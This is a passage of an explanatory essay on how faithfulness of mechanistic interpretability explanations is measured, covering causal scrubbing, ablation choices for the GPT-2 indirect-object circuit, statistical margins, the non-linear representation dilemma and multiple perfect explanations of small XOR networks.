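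The method helped improve a hypothesis about *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". The simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of the loss in a small language model. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised this to 86%. But some months after publication, one of the post's authors commented that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret such numbers: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." At 95%, they would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct, but below that they couldn't tell whether it was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful.

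### Errors that cancel

Another weakness of loss recovered is that it compares average losses, which can be equal even when two models give different answers. Two models that each get 90 of the same 100 yes-or-no questions right agree on every question if they make the same ten mistakes, but on only 80 if their mistakes are all on different questions. Their average losses are equal in both cases, so if one is the intact network and the other the scrubbed one, loss recovered is 100% either way.

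*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* constructs a case of this kind. The task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that number with a random one:

- In half of the cases the replacement is the same as the original, and the error stays at 2.
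- In a quarter, a 1 becomes −1. The sum falls by 2, which cancels the extra 2, and the error is 0.
- In a quarter, a −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4.

The mean error is still 2. Shuffled labels give 6, so loss recovered is (2 − 6)/(2 − 6), or 100%, although the swap changed the model's output half the time. (The post also claims 100% for a model that does no better than shuffled labels, but there the formula divides zero by zero.)

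The same post also reports evidence in the method's favour. It describes a model built to add four digits in a fixed order, and tests hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss grew as the hypotheses got more of the order wrong. Cancellation can only happen if scrubbing corrects some of the model's errors, so it is more likely when the model does its task badly. This model made no errors that scrubbing could correct.

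One of the developers of causal scrubbing replied that the method derives a prediction from a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses can make true predictions. They regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses. They also suggested searching for the set of permitted swaps that does the most damage, instead of making as many swaps as possible and averaging the results. The people who wrote the post agreed that this would avoid their examples, but thought the maximum damage might give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

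A reader proposed the simpler fix of comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the intact network's on each input. The reply was that networks contain noise that doesn't affect their average performance, and an explanation of why a network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce it. The reader answered that what looks like noise on one set of inputs can decide how the network behaves on another. Using the average is reasonable if the aim is to explain good average performance, but a measure of faithfulness shouldn't give 100% to an explanation that gets half the outputs wrong. According to the post, researchers at Redwood had also started to look at the loss on individual inputs.

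### Removing the rest of the network

An experimenter who scores a circuit can remove, or *ablate*, the components outside it in more than one way. Zero ablation sets a component's activity to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activity on a different input. The experimenter has to choose some replacement because the component's neighbours always receive a number from it.

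The best-known test case is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified in 2023 in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang's team measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. They removed the components outside the circuit by mean ablation, using averages from similar sentences with three different names. The circuit then produced 87% of the full network's logit difference.

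Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed the details of this test one by one. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections between components but tested it by ablating whole components. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every word than when ablating only at the positions where the circuit doesn't operate. Computing the averages from more sentences raised the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one. The version closest to the original claim, which ablated specific connections at specific words, had a median score well over 100%.

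A score above 100% means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full network does. This can happen when the ablation removes components that suppress the right answer, and Redwood Research mentions heads that do this in the same task. The target is exactly 100%, but a circuit can average 100% by overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both add up to 5, so dividing one average by the other gives 100%. But the circuit has 200% of the network's difference on the first sentence and 75% on the second, and the average of those percentages is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the scores were substantially higher. On a few sentences the circuit's score ran to tens of thousands of percent,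 as can happen when the network's own difference is close to zero. They concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences. (Whether it matters where the failures fall is a separate question.)

They also showed why no choice of ablation is simply correct. One of their test networks was tiny and compiled from a program, so its workings were known. It outputs the share of the characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in it carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits in this network by resampling, but judged the results against the circuit that zero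 ablation requires. All three of their search methods seemed to make mistakes. When judged against the circuit that matched the type of ablation, and with connections ablated throughout, all three were perfect.

The ablation method helps determine what the circuit has to do. With zero ablation, a circuit for the indirect-object task must include whatever leads GPT-2 to output a name at all. With mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name, the circuit only has to choose the right name. Redwood Research prefers resampling because it matches what people usually mean when they call a component irrelevant, which is that it carries no information the task needs, not that the network could do without its activity altogether.

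Resampling can still hide part of a mechanism if the other input is too similar. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a task with paired prompts that use the same variable name. Substituting activity from one prompt into its partner leaves the name in place, so a circuit can omit the part that copies the name to the end of the text without lowering its score. Good scores were easier to get with this kind of ablation, but the researchers found the circuits unsatisfying and switched to mean ablation.

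Later work has mostly confirmed that the choice of ablation method matters. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting language models to languages with little training data, compares a circuit with other sets of heads. Under zero ablation, one of these other sets had the highest faithfulness on several languages in one model, even though removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit. According to the paper, a set can score well because the network has spare capacity, or because the ablation also removed heads that interfered. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a component to take.

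Some methods are less sensitive to the choice of ablation than others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when other heads in the indirect-object task are removed. It scores rankings of the candidates on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on which of four kinds of ablation was used. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for what happens when heads are missing together, stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. These scores measure how well a method finds components, not how faithful a whole circuit is, but they suggest that some of the instability comes from testing components in isolation.

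The score also depends on the direction of the test. Asiaee ran GPT-2 on a sentence with the wrong information, but replaced the activity of a few heads with their activity on the sentence with the right information. Restoring three heads this way recovered 96.4% of the performance, and 13 recovered 97.2%. This test is less demanding than ablating everything else because the restored signal can travel through components outside the circuit, as Miller and colleagues point out. Asiaee also limited each result to between 0% and 100%, which keeps extreme sentences from dominating the average but hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

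### How many tests are enough?

Even after an experimenter has settled all these choices, the score is an estimate from a sample. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far off it is likely to be. If each test gives a number between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence the average of n independent tests is within

√( ln(40) / 2n )

of the true average. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that takes 738 tests. For a margin of 1 point, it takes about 18,400.

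This holds only if experimenters fix n in advance. If they check the score after every hundred tests and stop when they like it, each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are ranges that, with 95% probability, contain the true average at every point in the experiment. A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, giving later ones smaller and smaller shares. After 5,000 tests the margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a fixed sample of the same size.

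A cleverer method uses imaginary bets. To test whether the true score could be as low as 0.9, a tester starts with one unit of money and bets on every test that the network and the algorithm will match, at odds that would be fair if the score were 0.9. If the score is 0.9, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the score is higher. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each match multiplies the money by 1.05, so an unbroken run of 62 matches is enough to reach 20 units. In the experiment with handwritten digits, this method took 64 tests to establish that the model with the score of 99.0% had a score of at least 0.9, while the simpler method took 1,141.

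The margin of error affects which comparisons a researcher can make. At p = 0.5, merging neurons did 3.3 points better than dropping them at random when both were tested on the same swaps. The simpler method's margin of 6.7 points was too wide to show that this difference was real, but the betting method's margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough.

All of this concerns the average for the chosen swaps and the chosen measure. More tests at p = 0.1 would estimate the merged network's score of about 98% more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal that it scores 56% at p = 0.5. Asiaee says the method addresses how well we estimate a quantity, not whether that quantity captures the network's causal structure.

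### Better than chance

To judge whether a score is impressive, researchers need more than its margin of error. They compare the score with what they would expect if the circuit were nothing special. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised several such tests and applied them to six published circuits, two from networks compiled from programs and four from trained networks.

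Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal. *Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full network to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. *Independence* requires the network's performance without the circuit to have no statistical relationship with the full network's performance. *Minimality* requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than a connection added at random.

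The compiled circuits passed all three tests. Among the others, a circuit for induction passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing the documentation of Python code passed the minimality test. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 circuit for completing a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. In each test, a circuit passes unless the data show that it falls short of the ideal, so it is more likely to pass if the sample is too small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real shortfall. The equivalence test also lets errors cancel out, because it counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the network but ignores by how much. A circuit that is far better than the network on half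 the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

Another of their tests asks whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits, and all four circuits from trained networks did well. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's connections. That rules out luck, but it is a low bar. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat every random set. A test that all the candidates pass can't help anyone choose among them. (Random circuits are also only one kind of comparison, and with a flexible enough alignment map even an untrained network can score perfectly.)

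It is also unfair to compare a circuit found by searching with random ones, because the best of a thousand candidates will look good even if all of them are worthless. Asiaee suggests requiring stronger evidence in proportion to the number of candidates. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) goes further and repeats the entire search on data in which the labels within each pair are interchangeable, to measure how good a result the search produces when there is nothing to find.

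Testing a circuit by removing it, instead of keeping it and removing the rest, was unreliable. For both of the GPT-2 circuits, Shi and colleagues found that replacing the whole network's activity did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This happened when they used activity copied from altered sentences but not when they used zeros, so they attributed it to quirks of the data and advised against judging a circuit by this measure alone.

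They then deleted connections from the circuits, starting with those that mattered least. The indirect-object circuit could lose about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness, and the circuit for years could lose about half. Before these deletions, both circuits had outperformed random circuits nearly as large as the whole network.

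## Can almost any algorithm be made to score perfectly?

Besides choosing the inputs, the swaps and the measure, experimenters usually have to search for an alignment map. The more kinds of map they allow, the easier it is to find one that gives a high score. If they allow every kind, they run into a problem that philosophers have argued about since the 1980s.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

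In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a simple program that moves between a fixed set of states according to fixed rules. Suppose the program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock also changes as it warms or cools and its atoms move. Call its conditions in four successive minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define "the rock is in state A" as "the rock is in r₁ or r₃", and "the rock is in state B" as "the rock is in r₂ or r₄", then the rock goes through A, B, A, B. This method works for any program, as long as the rock never returns to exactly the same condition. John Searle made a similar point in 1992, claiming that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

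If this is right, we learn nothing about a brain or a computer from being told that it runs a particular program. Many philosophers concluded that the mapping was too loose, and in 1996 David Chalmers proposed two restrictions. First, the mapping must also hold for what the system *would* have done in other states, whereas Putnam's covers only what the rock actually did. Second, the program's state must consist of several parts, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, and the physical parts must affect one another in the way the program specifies.

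Exact abstraction includes both restrictions, since interventions test what would have happened and the algorithm's variables are the parts. This works well if each variable corresponds to its own group of neurons. In trained networks, though, researchers usually have to recode the activations first, as with the 20-degree rotation in the earlier example, and recoding brings back the old problem.

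### How to rescue a circuit that fails

In the circuit that failed the interchange test, D₁ compares the first pair but nothing uses the result, and the output copies the final answer from D₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a recoding that makes this circuit pass. B₁ is still D₁, but B₂ is now 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This gives B₂ the right value on ordinary inputs because D₂ is 1 exactly when the two comparisons give the same result, so comparing D₂ with D₁ recovers the result for the second pair.

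Here is the interchange from the earlier test, with 1, 1, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 0, 0, 1 as the source:

| | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swap puts B₁ = 0 next to B₂ = 1. Translated back, B₁ = 0 means that D₁ is 0, and B₂ = 1 means that D₁ and D₂ are equal, so D₂ is also 0. The circuit's output copies D₂, so it is "no", the same as the algorithm's. The outputs match in every other interchange for the same reason, so the IIA is 100%.

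The swap was supposed to change only the result for the first pair, but it also changed D₂, which holds the final answer. The experimenter wrote the translation from B₁ and B₂ back to D₁ and D₂, and that translation, not any part of the circuit, combines the two comparisons into an answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where each variable is in the low-level model.

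### The theorem

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that something like this is possible for nearly any network. Their alignment maps can recode each layer's activations in any reversible way that keeps the number of coordinates the same. They then assign separate groups of the new coordinates to the algorithm's variables. To intervene on a variable, the experimenter recodes the activations, swaps that variable's coordinates, reverses the recoding and runs the rest of the network.

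The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts, and of images with a fixed number of pixels.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the activations of each layer identify the input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
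4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map makes the network's output match the algorithm's under every interchange intervention, including those that swap several variables at once. With that map, the IIA is 100% regardless of how the network works.

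The pair-equality task illustrates the proof. We can read its 16 inputs as binary numbers from 0 to 15, so that 1, 1, 0, 0 is number 12 and 1, 0, 0, 1 is number 9. In a layer with three neurons, we can recode the activations on input 12 as (12, 12, 12), those on input 9 as (9, 9, 9), and so on, because each input produces different activations. The first coordinate stands for B₁, the second for B₂, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first determines the value of B₁ and the second determines the value of B₂. For example, a first coordinate of 9 means that B₁ is 0, because the first pair in 1, 0, 0, 1 doesn't match.

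Swapping B₁ from input 9 into input 12 gives (9, 12, 12). No input produces this triple, so the map's builder is still free to choose which activations it stands for. B₁ is 0 on input 9 and B₂ is 1 on input 12, so the algorithm would answer "no". The builder finds activations that no input produces and that make the network output "no", and lets (9, 12, 12) stand for them. Of the 4,096 possible triples, 16 come from real inputs. The builder fills in the other 4,080 in the same way, and the network passes every test.

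The spare activations don't run out even when there are infinitely many inputs. If a setting of the activations clearly favours one answer, a small enough change to it leaves the answer the same, so each answer has a continuous region of settings. The inputs and swaps can all be put in a list, and a continuous region contains more points than any list can hold, even an infinite one. The proof builds the map one layer at a time, and the spare coordinate carries a record of the earlier variables forward.

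A map of this kind is a lookup table. The builder runs the algorithm 4,080 times and records its answers, and the network contributes only a way to output "yes" and a way to output "no". The table also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. A billion inputs instead of 16 would produce more than 10^24 triples.

The assumptions are fairly plausible for real networks, though any of them could fail. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so different inputs can end up with the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly gives every input different activations when its weights are still random, at least if it computes with perfect precision. Some language models may also be unable to produce certain words whatever their activations are, although earlier research found this to be rare in practice.

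### Perfect scores for untrained networks

A theorem that a map exists doesn't show that anyone would find it, so Sutter and colleagues searched for maps with the usual method, which runs many interchanges and adjusts the map until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. They compared three kinds of map. *Identity maps* don't recode anything, so each variable has to correspond to a set of neurons. *Linear maps* can rotate or reflect the space of activations. *Non-linear maps* were reversible neural networks called RevNets, which can bend the space in complicated ways.

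The first task was pair equality again, except that each object was now a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. One algorithm compared both pairs and then compared the results. Another had only the first pair's comparison as a separate step. Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, the scores for both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps they were close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might therefore conclude that the network has finished its comparisons by the third layer, but that conclusion would depend on the choice of map.

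They then tried untrained networks with random weights. In the first layer, their most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs. Doing nothing scores about 50% on this test, so the score adjusted for that baseline is about 60%. This is well short of perfect, but the untrained networks contain no algorithm for pair equality.

More strikingly, non-linear maps gave perfect scores for untrained language models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training sets). The models came from the Pythia family, whose developers also released copies from many stages of training. The task was again to name the indirect object, as in the sentence about John and Mary. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Only the two largest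 models ever learned the task. For the largest, the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only started to get the task right after about 3,000 steps.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these models. The lookup table suggests how they could still pass. A swap between two different sentences produces a mixture that neither sentence produces alone, so the map can send it to activations that give the right answer. The network's own mistakes lower the score only when there is no swap or the base and source are the same.

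One algorithm, whose intermediate variable copies the first object, scored around 50% on the trained equality network with every kind of map. The source's first object almost never equals the base's second object, since both are lists of random numbers, so after a swap the algorithm nearly always treats the first pair as unequal. If a map leaves the network unchanged, the network gives the right answer when the base's first pair was already unequal, which is half the time. If a map transfers the result of the source's comparison, the network gives the right answer when the source's first pair was unequal, which is also half the time. To score higher, a map has to detect that the two objects came from different inputs, which requires detailed information about the objects.

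That information was still in the network. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through it and found no two with the same activations. But by the third layer, inputs with the same results for both comparisons could have nearly identical activations. The closest such pairs were only about 0.0003 apart, against 0.015 for pairs that differed on at least one comparison. The map scored over 99% on the examples used to fit it when there were only 1,000 of them, but stayed below about 55% with the full training set, probably because it didn't have the capacity to separate so many nearly identical activations.

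### Learning the map and testing it on new cases

One objection is that a map that memorises answers, like a lookup table, should fail on cases it hasn't seen. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues accept this, and call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting.

One of their own experiments supports the reply. In the main test on Pythia, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they used different names in each, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. So a fairly simple change to the test was enough to reveal that the untrained models' perfect scores apparently depended on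 using the same names in training and testing.

The equality task is less reassuring because untrained networks still scored above 80%, even though its inputs are random numbers and practically every test case was new. An untrained network's activations contain enough information about the input for a map to learn to compare the objects itself, so the map can generalise without memorising. Testing on new cases can therefore detect a map that memorises, but not necessarily one that has learned the task.

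Geiger, Harding and Icard rely on a stronger version of the reply. They write that Sutter's team found the maps strikingly hard to identify, and that reversible neural networks "could not even" learn them. The published results don't support this as a general statement. Reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for two of the three equality algorithms, and for untrained language models of every size. They couldn't learn a map for the algorithm that copies the first object. They also failed on one of five versions of the largest Pythia model that started from different random weights. Sutter and colleagues attribute that failure to poor training of the map.

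The maps were hard to learn. Scores on the language models stayed low for a long time before suddenly jumping, and the smaller models needed extra numerical precision. The remark may also be right about the lookup tables in the proof. A lookup table wouldn't work on new inputs, so the maps that did were presumably smoother. Still, these results should worry anyone who hoped that misleading maps would be too hard to find in practice. The language model results took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

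### Allowing only linear maps

Another reply is to restrict the maps in advance. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles, too few to encode a table of arbitrary answers. Most research of this kind already uses linear maps, on the assumption, called the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store each piece of information along one or a few directions in activation space.

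The best evidence for the restriction comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained, using interchange interventions, to implement a known algorithm. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair and at least one of the outer pairs match. Two algorithms always give the same answer on this task. One checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then whether either is true. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then whether both are true.

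| Algorithm trained into the network | Map | Score of that algorithm | Score of the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "both match" checks | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Middle pair checked separately | Linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| Either | Non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

These scores are from the layer where the training had placed the variables. The right algorithm could be identified both times with linear maps, but the two algorithms couldn't be distinguished with non-linear maps. However, the test favored linear maps because the training had put each variable into its own set of neurons. It doesn't show how well linear maps would work on a network that wasn't trained to store its variables in a particular way.

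Some networks do seem to store things non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. They stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a length along that direction, so no rotation could separate the positions from one another. Linear maps would miss such variables and might give a correct algorithm a low score. (At the time of writing, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no example in a large language model that had been trained in the ordinary way.)

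The restriction also needs a justification, which is hard to get from IIA. If researchers only try linear maps, the variables they find will all be linear, but that isn't evidence that nonlinear ones don't exist. In the largest Pythia model, scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while scores with complex maps were high throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this tempts them to trust the linear maps, but they can't turn it into an argument. They add that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also contribute part of the answer.

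Researchers knew before the theorem that linear maps can mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described what they called an "interpretability illusion", in which changing the activations along some direction has the expected effect, but through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A made-up network with three neurons shows how this can happen. Its input x is 0 or 1, and

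h₁ = x, h₂ = x, h₃ = 0, y = h₁ + 2h₃

The output y always equals x, and the network computes it through h₁. The neuron h₂ holds a copy of x that nothing uses, and h₃ would affect the output but is always 0. We can recode h₂ and h₃ as u = h₂ + h₃ and v = h₂ − h₃, which is a rotation and reflection apart from the scale. On every input, u equals x. If the base is x = 0 and the source is x = 1, swapping u gives u = 1 and v = 0, so h₂ = ½ and h₃ = ½, and the output becomes 0 + 2 × ½ = 1. In the opposite direction, h₃ becomes −½ and the output becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The output follows the source every time, so u scores perfectly as the network's record of x, even though the swap never changes h₁, the neuron that determines the output when the network runs normally.

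According to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the maps, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the paper it answers.) The made-up network gives some support to each side. Setting u does control the output, which is enough for someone who wants only control, but it gives a false picture of how the network normally gets its answer. Ablation would expose the error in this case, because replacing h₂ and h₃ with their averages leaves every answer unchanged.

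*Parasite Features* (2026) partly supports this worry. It gives conditions under which linear maps can find "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features together to imitate the variable that a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of the subject comes to control the grammatical number of the verb. More flexible maps make such findings more likely. The paper still suggests using them, together with harder tasks, when simple maps fail, because a variable that simple maps miss may still be present in non-linear form.

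*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter restriction, defining representations with linear maps that can't increase any difference between activations. Such a map couldn't recover a variable by greatly magnifying a faint trace, like the differences of 0.0003 in the equality network. But the restriction would still allow u in the made-up network, once u is scaled down, because the problem there is a strong signal that the network doesn't normally use.

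The remaining option is to penalise flexibility. An earlier debate concerned *probes*, small models that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the information. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a standard. The same remedies would help here, and comparison with an untrained network would be particularly useful. If a certain kind of map scores 100% on both the trained network and an untrained one, the trained network's score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

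### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible recoding makes the algorithm an exact abstraction of it, however contrived the recoding is. On this view, the rescued circuit does implement the pair-equality algorithm, and the theorem doesn't refute anything. But they deny that every such implementation claim explains the network's behaviour.

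They accept so much because of what they think causal explanation is for. On the *interventionist* account, which they broadly adopt, explaining an outcome means identifying what makes a difference to it, so that one can say what would happen if things were different and, in principle, control the outcome. A contrived map meets these demands because, for every change to the algorithm, it gives a change to the network that has the matching effect, and it allows one variable to be changed without changing the others. Philosophers could exclude contrived maps by requiring the parts to be "natural" or to already represent something, but they would then need to justify that requirement by something beyond control.

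Geiger, Harding and Icard find this reason in prediction. If we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, they can't see what more we could ask for. In practice, we see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do on other inputs, or after more training. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and we explain this by the pair-equality algorithm. We would then expect the child to cope with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child failed, we would decide that the explanation was wrong. An algorithm supports predictions like this only if the network can represent new inputs with the same variables, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is unlikely if the map is unrelated to how the network works.

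The lookup table has entries only for inputs 0 to 15, so it gives no value of B₁ for a seventeenth input. Someone could add an entry by running the algorithm by hand, but that prediction would come from the algorithm alone and could easily be wrong about the network.

Their case for calling such a network an implementation is less convincing. A contrived map does offer control, but the experimenter has to do much of the algorithm's work to exercise it. To set B₁ in the rescued circuit, for example, the experimenter has to calculate the new final answer and write it into D₂. Anyone who can write an answer directly into a network can control its output this way, without knowing anything about how the network normally arrives at one. It seems odd to say that the circuit implements a step that only the experimenter carries out.

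An IIA of 100% under an unrestricted map is no reason to prefer an algorithm to any other that solves the task and fits in the network. This is true whether we say that the network doesn't implement the algorithm or that it does so in a way that explains nothing. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one task to another. If so, no single rule such as "linear maps only" will work in every case, and researchers who report a score also have to say which maps they allowed and why those maps suit the network.

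## If two different algorithms both score well, which is the explanation?

Restricting the alignment map rules out many contrived perfect scores, but more than one algorithm can still pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) allowed no recoding of the activations. They used networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one, and many of these explanations had perfect scores.

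### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is the same as comparing one pair in the pair-equality task, except that 1 now means "different". The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and is always right.

There are several ways to compute XOR from the simpler operations AND, OR and NOT. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions to find out which method the network uses and where.

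In the first search, they started from the network and tried every possible circuit, deleting everything outside it. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, a simple operation such as AND or OR, by choosing a boundary between the activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. A reading was valid if each neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons that fed into it. The circuits had 535.8 valid readings each on average, or 45,543 in total.

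The second search started from two algorithms for XOR. It tried placing each algorithm's intermediate variables in every possible set of neurons and tested each placement with interchange interventions. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, in 159 placements altogether.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

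They also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and searched only its last few layers, which were small. Those layers contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any of these circuits can be joined to the untouched earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

### Rivals and rewordings

Two explanations of one network can both be right if they answer different questions or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on what the algorithm is or where it is in the network.

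This definition treats some compatible explanations as rivals. If a network holds two copies of a variable, "the variable is in this neuron" and "the variable is in that neuron" are both true, and they would conflict only if each included "and nowhere else". The definition also counts nested circuits separately. If a three-neuron circuit still works when a fourth neuron that does nothing is added, the two versions count as two explanations, although few people would call them different theories of the network.

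Some of the algorithms are rewordings too. For a second XOR network, the researchers tested all 56 formulas for XOR of limited depth, and four of them reached a perfect IIA:

1. NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)
2. NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))
3. Formula 2, AND (A OR B)
4. NOT (the part of formula 2 inside the outer NOT, OR NOT (A OR B))

The first means "not both, and at least one", which by De Morgan's law is equivalent to the second, "it isn't true that both are 1 or neither is". Their placements match too. Each formula puts "both" in one neuron and "at least one" in another, and they differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0. The third formula works out the answer and then checks again that at least one input is 1, and the fourth is the third reworded. So all four algorithms use the same idea, and two of them add a redundant check.

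The enormous number of readings has a different cause. The researchers list all 24 readings of one circuit in this second network, and the first two differ only at the output neuron. If N₁ and N₂ are the two neurons that feed it, the output is "not N₁" in one reading and "N₂ and not N₁" in the other.

| Input | N₁ | N₂ | "not N₁" | "N₂ and not N₁" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
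| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two readings differ only in the last row, which no input produces but an interchange can. If we run the network on 0, 1 but give N₂ the value it has on 1, 1, one reading predicts an output of 1 and the other predicts 0, so at least one must be wrong. Both passed because the search compared them only on ordinary inputs.

Interventions therefore eliminate many of the rivals. This network had 114,230 readings but only 12 perfect placements, spread over the four formulas, although part of the difference may come from the first search allowing more kinds of gate. Even so, in this network and most of the others in the study, a perfect IIA did not fully determine where the variables are.

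### The claim that one explanation is the real one

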